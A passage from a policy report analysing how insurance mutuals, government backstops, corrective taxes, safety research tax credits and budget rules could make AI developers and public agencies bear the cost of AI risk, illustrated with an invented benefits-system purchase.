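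*F* = (Σᵢ √*c*ᵢ)²

The government pays the difference between *F* and the total contributions. If three developers give $1M each, the square roots are 1,000 each and add up to 3,000, which is squared to give the project $9M, of which $6M is public money. If one developer alone gives $3M, the project receives only that $3M. The rule treats support from several developers as a sign that the research is useful to the whole industry.

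It also corrects the incentive to let others pay. Suppose each extra dollar of research saves each of three developers $0.40. The research is worth $1.20 to the three together, but no developer would spend a dollar to save $0.40. Under the matching rule, when all three give the same amount, a small extra contribution from one adds three times as much to the project. An extra dollar then saves that developer $1.20, so it will contribute.

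In general, a developer keeps giving until another dollar brings it only one dollar of benefit. An extra dollar from developer *i* adds (Σⱼ √*c*ⱼ)/√*c*ᵢ dollars to the project, so the developer stops when its benefit from one more dollar of research equals √*c*ᵢ/Σⱼ √*c*ⱼ. Across all developers, these fractions add up to 1. The developers therefore fund research until another dollar of it is worth exactly one dollar to all of them combined, which is the best amount for the group.

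That amount is best for society only if the fees make developers bear the full expected harm. If experts underestimate the risk, developers will value the research too little. Developers may also favor projects that reassure the surveyed experts over projects that find new dangers.

The rule is also easy to exploit. A developer could turn a $3M grant into $9M by passing the money through three companies that each give $1M. Two developers could fund each other's favourite projects for the same reason. Trout says the scheme would need defences against both. The cost could also grow quickly. Ten contributions of $1M would require $90M of public money, so the government would need to limit the total. Money spent on research would not be available for victims, and taxpayers would have to honour the promise after a disaster.

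### A mutual owned by the developers

In 2025, Trout proposed compulsory catastrophe insurance, preferably through a developers' mutual. Each leading developer would need at least about $2 billion of cover, including for failures of critical infrastructure and for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harms, which insurers usually exclude. Trout expects that the private market will not supply this cover. Based on conversations with insurers, Trout estimates that a few might sell several hundred million dollars of cover for an annual premium of 6% to 10% of the limit. At those rates, $300 million of cover would cost $18 million to $30 million a year. A site with one nuclear reactor can be insured for $500 million at about $1.1 million a year, and at that rate $300 million of cover would cost $0.66 million a year.

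The government would encourage developers to form the mutual, which would return any surplus to them. If they refused, the government could make insurers form a joint pool, which would probably charge more. The mutual could borrow engineers from its members to inspect models. It would also have an important advantage over the 2024 scheme, because its members would lose money if they underestimated the risk, whereas experts in a survey lose nothing for honest mistakes.

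So few members would also struggle to raise enough money. In the nuclear industry, a charge of $158 million per reactor raises $15 billion because there are 95 reactors. Five AI developers would have to pay $3 billion each to raise as much, and a flaw common to their models could cause losses for several of them at once. Trout also notes that an insurer with a monopoly might oppose higher standards that would increase its policyholders' liability.

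The mutual would have little reason to prevent losses above its limit. If a disaster cost $100 billion and the mutual owed $2 billion, it would bear 2% of the loss. Trout and colleagues therefore combine a mutual with other sources of money, including catastrophe bonds, whose investors lose some or all of their money if a specified disaster happens. This cover is expensive because investors must put up the full amount in advance. Such bonds provide only about 0.5% of cyber insurance. A government backstop would cover the largest losses. In return, the government could demand security measures, disclosure and premiums. It could also give insurers summary results from classified tests of dangerous capabilities. A survey like the one Trout proposed in 2024 could help set the premium for the backstop, which has no private price.

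### Proposals for a backstop in 2026

*The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (Allen 2026), written for the Washington think tank CSIS, proposes four policies to help the United States develop a robust market for AI insurance. A law review article, *Government-Backed Insurance for Artificial Intelligence Technologies*, proposes a government-backed scheme modelled on Price-Anderson. By December, neither a bill to create such a scheme nor an official study of one seems to have attracted much attention.

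The main federal proposals dealt with other questions. A bipartisan House draft from June would require large developers to report critical safety incidents and authorise $100M a year for a federal centre that evaluates AI, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan ‘Great American AI Act’ draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*. In October, a House Democrat released a draft to make it easier for victims to sue developers. Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* reports that the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee published a framework for catastrophic AI risks the same day.

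Other proposals would protect developers from liability. The White House asked Congress in March to limit penalties on developers when other people use their models unlawfully, according to Mondaq's *White House AI Framework Stakes Out National Policy Position* (2026). In Illinois, OpenAI supported a bill that would limit developers' liability for disasters that kill or seriously injure at least 100 people or cause $1 billion in property damage. To qualify for the limit, a developer would have to publish safety reports and show that it had not acted intentionally or recklessly, according to Tech Newsday's *OpenAI supports state bill limiting liability for catastrophic AI harm* (2026).

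Those conditions give developers some reason to take care, but reactor owners pay much more for limited liability. They must buy insurance and help pay for one another's accidents. A state that limits AI developers' liability without a similar charge moves part of the risk to victims and taxpayers. Even a crude fee based on compute would recover some of the cost of that risk, although it would do little to reward safer developers.

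## Taxes and tax credits

A corrective tax charges a firm the external cost of each additional unit of a harmful activity. The firm gets nothing in return, unlike when it pays fees for government cover.

In the benefits purchase, the tax could be charged per wrong decision. If the claimant bears $800 of the $1,000 that each error costs, the tax is $800 per error. System A's supplier would owe $3.2M a year for 4,000 errors, and System B's supplier would owe $1.6M for 2,000. Either supplier would save money by preventing any error that costs less than $800 to prevent.

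If both suppliers passed on the full tax, A would cost the agency $13.2M and B $13.6M. The agency also spends $200 per error on appeals, which brings both totals to $14.0M. Even an official who ignored claimants' losses would then have no financial reason to prefer A.

### Choosing what to tax

According to Faivre and Cen, a corrective tax needs a base (the thing it taxes) that officials can verify from records, that closely tracks the harm, and that the taxpayer can reduce. Few AI harms have such a base, so most proposals tax something easier to count.

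| Base | Can officials measure it? | Does it track danger? | How could firms avoid it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing power | Fairly easily, from purchases or data-centre records | Loosely, because larger models can do more damage | Build their own data centres, move abroad or stay just below a threshold |
| Tokens (units of text a model processes) | Easily, when a provider bills for them | Poorly, because the count ignores how carefully the model works | Run models in-house |
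| Revenue or profit | Easily for a whole firm, but not for its AI work | Barely | Book profits abroad or describe AI income as something else |
| Incidents | Only if they come to light | Closely, but after the harm | Hide them or dispute the cause |

Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Position*, propose a surcharge on tokens at the point of sale. They intend it to address economic harms from automation, such as lost tax revenue and lower living standards, rather than accidents. The Tax Foundation, a US think tank, says it is foolish to design policies to slow AI adoption, and blames Japan's long stagnation partly on its slow adoption of software.

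A token tax intended as a safety measure could put safer systems at a disadvantage. Suppose System B makes fewer errors than System A because it checks every decision a second time, and so uses twice as many tokens. A tax that cost A's supplier $1.0M would cost B's supplier $2.0M, and B's price disadvantage would grow from $2.0M to $3.0M.

A tax on data-centre computing covers both training AI models and using them. Faivre and Cen warn that large firms could avoid a tax on purchased computing by building their own data centres, unless the government also taxed internal use. Governments could instead tax electricity. Virginia's lawmakers have approved what appears to be the first US tax tied directly to data centres' electricity use. But an electricity tax applies equally to AI and to unrelated services in the same building.

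Taxing training also has a drawback for safety. Many suppliers retrain a general model for a particular task, and Faivre and Cen point out that a tax on all training could lead them to use the model unchanged. A claims supplier might then skip retraining its model on the benefit rules. A size threshold would spare small suppliers, but developers would redesign their models to stay just below it.

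Revenue and profit taxes are easier to collect but do little to reward care. A developer that gave away a harmful model would owe nothing on it. To tie the tax more closely to risk, Faivre and Cen suggest lower rates for firms whose systems do well on safety benchmarks, though they expect firms to game the tests. They also suggest using firms' own marketing to decide which ones count as AI firms. A company that advertised an AI product would pay the tax, which would discourage exaggerated claims as well.

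Of the possible tax bases, incidents track harm most closely, and a tax on them could work where victims rarely sue. If officials recheck a random sample of benefit decisions, they can estimate the annual number of errors and charge the supplier for all of them. For a severe incident, the tax would fail as liability does, because a supplier with too few assets to pay damages could not pay the tax either.

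Even a poorly targeted tax can pay for oversight. In the 2026 fiscal year, Congress provided up to $10 million for the federal centre that evaluates AI, according to Faivre and Cen. A 0.1% levy on a hypothetical $100 billion of AI sales would raise ten times as much. Tobacco companies already help pay for their own regulation through fees to the FDA. But Congress would have to pass a law reserving the money for oversight, or it could go to unrelated spending.

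### Political advantages and moral limits

Taxes are easier to pass in the US Senate than most other AI rules. Most major bills need 60 of the 100 votes to overcome a filibuster, but Faivre and Cen note that Congress can pass tax changes by simple majority through a procedure called budget reconciliation. The procedure excludes provisions that affect the budget only incidentally. Congress might therefore pass an AI tax this way and still need 60 Senate votes for the safety standards that would tie the tax to risk.

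Large AI firms could also weaken a tax by lobbying before it passes. They have more money and expertise than the people the tax would help. Faivre and Cen cite evidence that companies that lobby more tend to pay lower effective tax rates.

Faivre and Cen have doubts about taxing discrimination or loss of privacy, even if officials could measure the harm perfectly, because a price implies that some violation is acceptable. For some victims, the loss is also so much larger than any feasible payment that a tax would trivialise it.

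### A plan to reward safety

Governments can also use tax credits to lower the cost of safety research. In *Racing to Safety*, Eyal-Cohen and Arbel (2026) say that AI developers spend tens to hundreds of times more on making systems powerful than on making them safe. They argue that a tax credit can make safety research profitable without making other research unprofitable.

The first part of their plan is a tax credit for safety research. According to the tax scholar Narotzki, who reviewed a 2025 draft, the credit would cover work such as testing AI systems' resistance to attack, making them behave as intended, and developing methods to explain their decisions. With a 25% credit, a $10M project would cost the developer $7.5M.

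Large developers can already afford such projects, but Arbel argues that the credit would change how they divide money and computing power between teams. He says that OpenAI promised its safety team 20% of the computing power the company had secured, but left the team with only 1% to 2%. A credit might help a research director argue for a larger share, although a company that broke a public promise might not change its allocation for a modest subsidy.

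The second part would reward buyers of certified systems, perhaps with a tax credit worth 10% of the price of each token. Arbel's model is the tax credit for energy-efficient appliances, which he says led foreign manufacturers to redesign products for the American market. A credit would not help the benefits agency, because it pays no income tax. For a private insurer choosing between the same two systems, B would still cost more, at $10.8M after the credit.

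Third, the government would take back tax benefits from unsafe developers and spend the money on public safety research. The threat of repayment gives developers only a weak reason to take care. A developer that had claimed $25M in credits and had a 1% chance of a failure that triggered repayment would have an expected loss of $0.25M, and one that had never claimed the credit would lose nothing. TaxProf Blog's *Eyal & Arbel* (2025) reports that the 2025 draft also included escalating tax penalties. These could apply to developers that had never claimed the credit.

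Americans for Responsible Innovation (2025), an advocacy group, proposed a simpler 25% credit for AI security research. To qualify, a developer would have to spend more on such research than in the previous year and publish its findings. Axios (2025) reported that the group lobbied Republicans to include the credit in that year's reconciliation bill.

The spending condition is meant to avoid paying for work that developers already do, but it can distort their plans. If the credit covered only the increase in spending, an extra dollar of research this year would earn 25 cents but reduce next year's credit by 25 cents, because it would raise the baseline by a dollar. If the credit covered all qualifying research, a developer that spent $100M last year would get nothing for spending $100M again, but about $25M for spending slightly more.

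### What the orphan drug credit achieved

Arbel's main precedent is the Orphan Drug Act of 1983, which encouraged American companies to develop drugs for diseases too rare to be profitable. Companies received a tax credit for 50% of the cost of clinical trials and could deduct the rest from taxable income. Together, the credit and deduction covered about 70% of the cost, according to *Pharmaceutical policy and innovation for rare diseases*. In 2017, Congress agreed to halve the credit to 25% (Brennan 2017, *Senate, House Agree to Cut Orphan Drug Research Credit in Half*).

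According to Center Forward (2025), a policy group, the FDA had approved 38 drugs for rare diseases before the Orphan Drug Act and has granted more than 1,100 approvals since. The increase is smaller than it looks, because one drug can receive several approvals. Medical science also advanced over those four decades, so the Act may not explain all of the increase.

The credit was only one part of the Act, and it had little effect at first. *Orphans in the Market*, a history of the policy, says most drug companies remained reluctant to invest after 1983. In 1985 Congress extended another of the Act's rewards, seven years without competition, to patented drugs as well as unpatented ones. Nobody can tell from the approvals how much each reward contributed, so the approvals are weak evidence that a credit alone would work for AI safety.

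The orphan drug credit has also been expensive. A Senate committee estimated that a reduced version would provide $29.7 billion in credits from 2018 to 2027. RAPS (2017), which covers drug regulation, compared this with a Treasury estimate of $75 billion. Some researchers think orphan drugs are now at least as profitable as other drugs, according to *Evidence available and used by the Food and Drug Administration*.

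Critics also object that some companies claimed the credit for drugs that already had a large market. In 2017, a Senate committee proposed denying the credit to companies that repurposed mass-market drugs, according to KFF Health News' *The Orphan Drug Machine*. The House considered a similar restriction in 2021, the industry group NCBIO (2021) reported.

### When firms relabel ordinary work as safety research

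Much of AI developers' work improves both safety and performance, which makes a safety tax credit easier to misuse. Training a model to reliably follow instructions, for example, makes it less likely to cause harm and easier to sell. A developer could claim the credit for this work even if it would have done it anyway.

*Notching R&D Investment with Corporate Income Tax Cuts in China* (Chen, Liu, Suárez Serrato and colleagues, 2021) suggests how common relabelling can be. It examines a scheme that cut a firm's profit tax from 25% to 15% if its research spending reached a set share of sales, which was 3% for large firms. A large firm with sales of 1,000M yuan, profits of 100M yuan and research spending of 2.9% of sales could save 10M yuan in tax by relabelling another 1M yuan of its costs as research.

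Many firms reported research spending just above the threshold, and their other administrative costs were unusually low. This suggests that they had relabelled some of those costs as research. The researchers estimated that relabelling accounted for about 24% of reported research spending.

A similar rate of relabelling would make a safety credit expensive. Suppose a developer spends $100M on safety research, then reports $160M after the government introduces a 25% credit. If a quarter of the $160M is other spending relabelled as safety research, genuine safety spending has risen by only $20M, while the credit has cost the government $40M.

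Credits also pay for genuine research that firms would have done anyway. *The effects on clinical trial activity of direct funding and taxation policy* cites a review of a generous Australian research incentive introduced in 1985. For every $10M of spending, the incentive led companies to invest only another $1.67M, which the review described as high.

Arbel argues that developers have little reason to cheat. They already spend heavily on capability, so an elaborate scheme to divert a modest subsidy would not be worth the damage to their reputation. This argument holds if cheating would require a firm to redirect its researchers, but a firm can relabel existing work with very little effort.

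Tax officials already audit tax claims for research. *Tax Levers for a Safer AI Future* (Arbel, 2025) proposes that the US tax authority build on this experience, require detailed safety records and use industry benchmarks as they emerge. The courts have supported strict record-keeping. Baker McKenzie's *United States* reports that in one case the Tax Court refused to accept "shortcut estimates" of research activity and wanted evidence such as records of time spent.

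Such records can prove that an engineer spent 40 hours improving a model, but not that the improvement was for safety. Benchmarks may not prove it either, because many safety scores rise with general capability. Narotzki notes that tax officials may lack the expertise to judge these claims and may need outside specialists.

A government could instead decide which projects qualify before the work begins. Drug companies must get the FDA to designate a drug as an orphan before they can claim the credit, the Congressional Research Service explains. An AI safety agency could approve projects the same way, leaving the tax authority to check only the spending. The publication rule proposed by Americans for Responsible Innovation would also help, because developers would be less willing to relabel valuable capability research if they then had to show competitors the results. However, the group would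 let developers withhold details for security reasons, and some might use this exception to protect trade secrets.

### Whether cheaper computing makes disaster more likely

A tax credit that developers can claim for any computing makes all computing cheaper. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) examines how cheaper computing might affect the risk of disaster. In its model, developers race to build a powerful AI system, and each buys computing power and divides it between performance and safety. Better performance improves a developer's chance of winning, while more safety work reduces the chance of a disaster that would hurt all the developers.

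A developer that uses *X*ₚ of its computing for performance and *X*ₛ for safety achieves

*p* = *B* *X*ₚᵝ and *s* = *A* *X*ₛᵅ *p*⁻ᶿ

Here *p* is performance and *s* is the odds that the developer avoids causing a disaster. *A* and *B* are constants, and α and β measure how quickly safety and performance improve with more computing. θ measures how much harder a system becomes to make safe as its performance rises.

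When the developers are identical, more expensive computing makes disaster less likely if θ is greater than α/β, and more likely if θ is smaller. If a developer doubles both kinds of computing, *s* is multiplied by 2 raised to the power α − θβ. Suppose α and β are both 0.5 and the chance of disaster is 1%. Doubling both kinds raises the chance to about 1.4% if θ is 2, but lowers it to about 0.8% if θ is 0.5. A developer could offset the increase by giving most of the extra computing to safety, but would then risk losing the race.

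Jensen and colleagues think a significant trade-off between safety and performance is probably the more likely case, which gives some support to a tax on computing. However, they found far less research on how computing improves safety than on how it improves performance, so a government could not be confident which side of α/β it was on.

In the model, a small subsidy to a single developer can make disaster more likely, but a very large one makes it almost impossible, because rivals can no longer compete and the winner can concentrate on safety. This result assumes that the developer would lose something in a disaster and that the prize for winning is fixed. A very large subsidy also leaves one company in control of the technology, a danger that is not included in the model.

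A newer model supports the idea that the effect depends on competition. UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* reports that giving firms more resources may improve safety when there are few competitors. Dziuda, one of the researchers, suggests limiting the number of competitors and then supporting those that remain.

In Jensen and colleagues' model, each developer pays the same price for computing whether or not it is used for safety, so the results do not apply to a credit limited to genuine safety work. Such a credit should shift spending toward safety. But if developers can relabel any computing as safety work, the credit becomes a general computing subsidy, which increases risk when θ is greater than α/β.

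## Recording AI risk in government budgets

Taxes and charges on suppliers can make a riskier system more expensive, but an agency also cares about its own budget. In the benefits purchase, System A would cost the agency $10.0M a year plus $0.8M to handle appeals, and System B would cost $12.0M plus $0.4M. System A is $1.6M cheaper for the agency, although it costs society $1.5M more. Budget rules can correct this by making the agency pay for more of the harm, or at least record it.

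### Who pays when the government loses in court

In the United States, an agency often pays nothing when a court orders the government to compensate someone the agency has harmed. The Congressional Research Service's *The Judgment Fund* (2013) explains that the money comes from the Judgment Fund, a permanent appropriation with no fixed limit that Congress created in 1956. Before then, agencies generally had to ask Congress for money each time the government lost a lawsuit, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense's *Judgment Fund Fact Sheet* (2026). With the fund in place, victims no longer have to wait for Congress to approve their compensation.

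The Judgment Fund pays most court judgments and Justice Department settlements if the agency involved has no money of its own that it can legally use, according to the Bureau of the Fiscal Service's *Judgment Fund*. Agencies must repay the Fund only for awards in contractor disputes under the Contract Disputes Act and in whistleblowing and discrimination claims by federal employees under the No FEAR Act of 2002.

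If officials ignored signs that System A was failing and a claimant won damages for their negligence, the Fund would normally pay and the agency would owe nothing. But if the agency cancelled A's contract and a court found that it had no right to, the agency would have to repay the Fund for the supplier's award. It would also have to repay the Fund for any award to an employee it had punished for reporting the fault. An agency that is unsure whether a system is safe may therefore risk more of its own money by cancelling the contract than by leaving the system running.

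Even the agency's duty to repay the Judgment Fund is weak. The Treasury demands repayment 30 business days after paying a contractor, and the agency then has 45 business days to repay or make other arrangements, according to the Bureau of the Fiscal Service's *Reimbursing the Judgment Fund*. GAO's *Reimbursements to Permanent Judgment Appropriation under Contract Disputes Act* (1987) concluded that if an agency refused, nobody could do much except tell Congress.

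Making agencies repay every award would still leave out most of the harm from wrongful refusals. Many people hurt by a government decision cannot win damages, and those who prove they were entitled to a benefit usually get only the benefit itself, paid from the programme's own money.

### The loss that a liability cap leaves with the state

System B's supplier would pay at most $12M after a $150M incident, which gives it little reason to prevent one. If the government compensated claimants in full, it would pay the other $138M. At a 1% annual chance, that is an expected cost of $1.38M a year, which appears in no agency's budget. If the liability of System A's supplier were also capped at one year's fees, the government would bear $140M of the loss, an expected cost of $2.8M a year at a 2% annual chance.

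The agency could not realistically save for such an incident. At $1.38M a year, it would need 100 years to save $138M, and there is about a 10% chance that the incident would happen in the first ten. An ordinary yearly appropriation could not cover it either, since $138M is more than 11 times the price of the system.

HM Treasury's *Government as Insurer of Last Resort* (2020) argues that it should be clear how the central government, departments and private firms will share losses. A finance ministry could make this clear by charging the agency each year for the expected loss. The table adds two possible charges to the agency's existing costs.

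| Invented yearly cost to the agency | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Price and appeals | $10.8M | $12.4M |
| Adding a charge for the state's share of a severe incident | $13.6M | $13.78M |
| Adding a charge for claimants' losses from routine errors | $16.8M | $15.38M |

A charge for severe incidents alone would nearly eliminate A's cost advantage, but the agency would still choose A. B becomes cheaper only if the agency also pays the $800 that each routine error costs a claimant. To keep these charges from forcing cuts to services, the ministry could raise the agency's budget by the same fixed amount whether it chose A or B. The agency would then keep the savings from choosing B.

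England already charges hospitals for negligence through yearly contributions to NHS Resolution, but the liability remains very large. UKGI's *Annual Report on the UK Government's Contingent Liabilities 2026* (2026) puts the expected cost of the government's contingent liabilities at £268 billion in March 2025. Clinical negligence and nuclear decommissioning account for £185 billion of that. The liability might have been larger without the contributions, but the total suggests charging public bodies is not enough to control a risk.

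### Reserves, insurance and disclosure

The charges could go into a central reserve. If 100 agencies each ran a system with B's risk, they would pay in $138M a year, enough to cover one severe incident. If the systems failed independently, there would be a 26% chance of two or more incidents in the same year. A flaw in a shared model could cause far more incidents, so the government would still need to back the reserve with its power to borrow.

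That power also weakens the case for saving the money at all. A government in debt that sets aside $138M keeps paying interest on borrowing it could have repaid. HM Treasury's *Guidance for managing government's implicit liabilities* (2025) says that government should generally not hold a fund when taxpayers bear all the risk, but allows funds that an industry pays for through a levy.

Britain's Contingencies Fund lends departments money they need before Parliament has approved it. HM Treasury's *Contingencies Fund Account 2025-26* reports a limit of £17.1 billion and 11 advances totalling £4.5 billion. A similar fund could let an agency keep paying benefits after a severe AI incident, but it would not give the agency a reason to prevent one.

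If the agency bought $50M of insurance above the supplier's cap, the state's share of the loss would fall from $138M to $88M. The insurer would expect to pay $0.5M a year in claims and would charge more than that to cover its costs and profit. Governments can usually bear such losses more cheaply by spreading them over many taxpayers. The agency might still find a quote useful, because an insurer that wanted much more to cover A than B would be giving an opinion, backed by its own money, that A is riskier.

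Disclosure is the least expensive remedy but also the weakest, because the agency would still save money by choosing A even if it had to publish its maximum exposure of $138M and its expected loss of $1.38M a year. Breaking a disclosure rule may also carry little penalty. Parallel Parliament's *National Savings & Investments* (2025) reports that the British state savings bank NS&I apologised in December 2025 for taking on two contingent liabilities before telling Parliament. But payment can come due years after the decision, as it did with Robodebt's late settlements, and a record made at the time of purchase would at least show who accepted the risk.

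It seems best to charge the agency every year and have the treasury borrow in a bad year. The charge gives the agency a reason to choose B, and the borrowing means it doesn't have to save for a century. Publishing the charge would let outsiders challenge the estimate behind it.

### Rules for guarantees and indemnities

A contingent liability is a cost the government must meet only if an uncertain event happens. Common examples are guarantees (promises to repay someone else's debt) and indemnities (promises to cover someone else's loss). In Britain, HM Treasury's *Contingent Liability Approval Framework* sets out how the Treasury scrutinises both. When the framework began in 2017, it applied to unusual or contentious liabilities over £3M. Departments had to justify the liability, state the maximum exposure, compare the risk with the return, explain how they would manage the risk and show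 that they could afford the liability.

A specialist unit at UK Government Investments (UKGI), a government-owned company, helps departments assess, quantify and price these risks. UKGI's *CLCC guidance* (2023) tells departments to consider charging private firms whose risks they take on. In its annual report, UKGI also aims to assess whether the government charges enough for the risks it takes.

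Suppose the benefits agency were British. If it promised to pay any claims against B's supplier above $12M, the promise would be an indemnity, and the framework would apply. If it only agreed not to recover more than $12M from the supplier, the framework might not apply, because the agency would not have promised to pay anyone. The state could lose $138M either way, so a budget rule for AI should cover losses that an agency agrees not to recover as well as losses it promises to pay.

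American law has a similar gap. The Antideficiency Act forbids federal officials from committing money that Congress has not provided. An open-ended indemnity breaks this rule because nobody knows what it will cost, so an agency can agree to one only if another law authorises it. A standard federal contract clause also makes such indemnities unenforceable in a software supplier's licence terms. But the Act generally does not stop an agency from accepting a liability cap.

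The Federal Credit Reform Act of 1990 is a better model for recording the risk. Before the Act, budgets showed no cost for a loan guarantee in the year an agency granted it, and recorded one only if the borrower defaulted. Agencies must now estimate the present value of what they expect to pay, minus fees and recoveries, and must have an appropriation for that amount before they grant the guarantee. Suppose an agency guarantees a $100M loan with a 5% chance of default, expects to recover 40% after a default and charges a $1.0M fee. Ignoring interest, it must budget 5% × $60M − $1.0M, or $2.0M.

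Under a similar rule, an agency signing a five-year AI contract would need $6.9M at signing for system B's severe risk, or $14.0M for system A's, before discounting. The official would see this difference before choosing a system.

The estimate would be much less reliable for AI than for loans, because lenders have records of many past defaults. The Act also provides money automatically if a guarantee costs more than expected, so an agency that underestimated the cost doesn't have to cover the difference. For AI, a central unit would judge the risk better than the agency that wants to buy the system.

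### Rescues that the public merely expects

A government may also pay for losses it never promised to cover. The Treasury's 2025 guidance calls these implicit liabilities and gives the example of the £137 billion of public money that Britain used to rescue banks after the financial crisis. It tells departments to estimate the expected cost as

probability × economic cost × share that the government would meet

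Suppose thousands of employers depend on one AI payroll supplier, and there is a 1% chance each year of a failure that costs the economy £10 billion. If the government would meet 40% of that cost, its expected loss is £40 million a year, even though it has signed no agreement to pay.

Under the guidance, the preferred approach is for the government to leave such losses with private firms by making clear that it will not cover them. This works only if people believe the government, and few would if wages stopped across the country. In that case, the government can replace the expectation of a rescue with an explicit promise to cover losses up to a limit, in return for a fee. For example, Pool Re, a British terrorism reinsurer owned by insurers, pays the government a premium for a guarantee and must repay any money it draws.

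Such a promise can also be temporary. After private insurers stopped covering airlines against terrorism in September 2001, the British government set up an insurance scheme that charged commercial premiums. The scheme stopped issuing policies in late 2002, once private cover was available again. A similar scheme could cover AI suppliers while insurers gained experience, although that might take much longer than a year.

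The guidance has weaknesses as a way to control AI risk. It doesn't require departments to report implicit liabilities formally, as they must with contingent ones, and it excludes costs that arise mainly in the public sector, which would probably include the costs of a benefits system failure. Departments are also expected to pay from their own budgets first, and the Treasury will consider helping only with costs that are "genuinely unforeseeable, unaffordable, and unabsorbable". A department that carefully records the chance of an AI disaster could therefore weaken its own case for help, because it would have shown that the disaster was foreseeable. The Treasury could remove this disincentive by promising not to hold an honest estimate against a department.

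### AI in official fiscal-risk reports

Britain's fiscal watchdog, the Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR), has estimated how AI might affect tax revenue but not what AI accidents might cost. Its *Fiscal risks and sustainability* (2025), which updates a register of 50 risks, discusses AI as a possible boost to productivity. The 2026 edition adds a scenario in which AI cuts the share of national income paid as wages and salaries from 40% to 20% by 2075–76. Tax revenue would then be nearly 4% of GDP lower than in the main projection, because the government taxes profits less heavily than wages.

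The 2026 report also lists wider fiscal risks from AI, including higher unemployment, the cost of retraining workers and profits that accrue abroad. It does not list accidents or misuse, partly because the 2026 edition covers pressures over 50 years rather than sudden shocks. Earlier work had a similar focus. An International Monetary Fund (IMF) paper from June 2024 covered jobs, inequality and taxes, and a US Congressional Budget Office (CBO) report from December 2024 dealt mainly with growth, employment and the federal budget.

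Other officials have warned about harm from AI without estimating the cost of that harm. In May 2026, the UK Treasury, the Bank of England and the financial regulator said that leading AI models could already outperform skilled human hackers, as Insurance Journal's *UK Firms Should Take Steps to Limit Risks From Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) said in July that recent advances in AI had increased cyber and operational risks to financial stability.

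The UK's Office for Budget Responsibility could estimate part of the cost of AI risk using its existing scenario for a major cyberattack on critical infrastructure. In that scenario, government borrowing rises by 1.1% of GDP in the year of the attack, or about £33 billion if GDP is £3 trillion. If AI raised the annual chance of such an attack by one percentage point (an invented figure), expected borrowing would rise by about £330 million a year. People could dispute the probability, but publishing a range would be more useful than leaving the cost out.

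### Oversight as a running cost

Testing and supervision cost money every year, unlike a severe incident, but much of that cost comes out of staff budgets, so it doesn't appear in the price of the software. In the benefits purchase, it could come to $4.0M a year.

| Invented oversight cost | Per year |
|---|---|
| Rechecking 1,000 decisions a month | $0.24M |
| Reviewing 200,000 proposed refusals | $1.0M |
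| Three full retests after changes to the system | $0.7M |
| Keeping 20 trained officials for urgent claims, at $105,600 each | $2.1M |

That cost is about 40% of System A's price, and the agency would have to pay it even if a supplier offered the system for $1. An agency that budgets only for the software may later be unable to afford supervision.

Agencies are also tempted to cut oversight, because the savings are immediate and the harm falls mostly on other people. With System A, officials' reviews of refusals cost $1.0M a year and prevent $2.0M of harm. But they save the agency only $0.4M in appeals, so the agency would gain $0.6M a year by ending them, while society would lose $1.0M. Charging the agency for claimants' losses would remove this incentive. Without such a charge, the finance ministry could approve the software and its oversight as a single budget and stop the agency from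 spending the oversight money on anything else.
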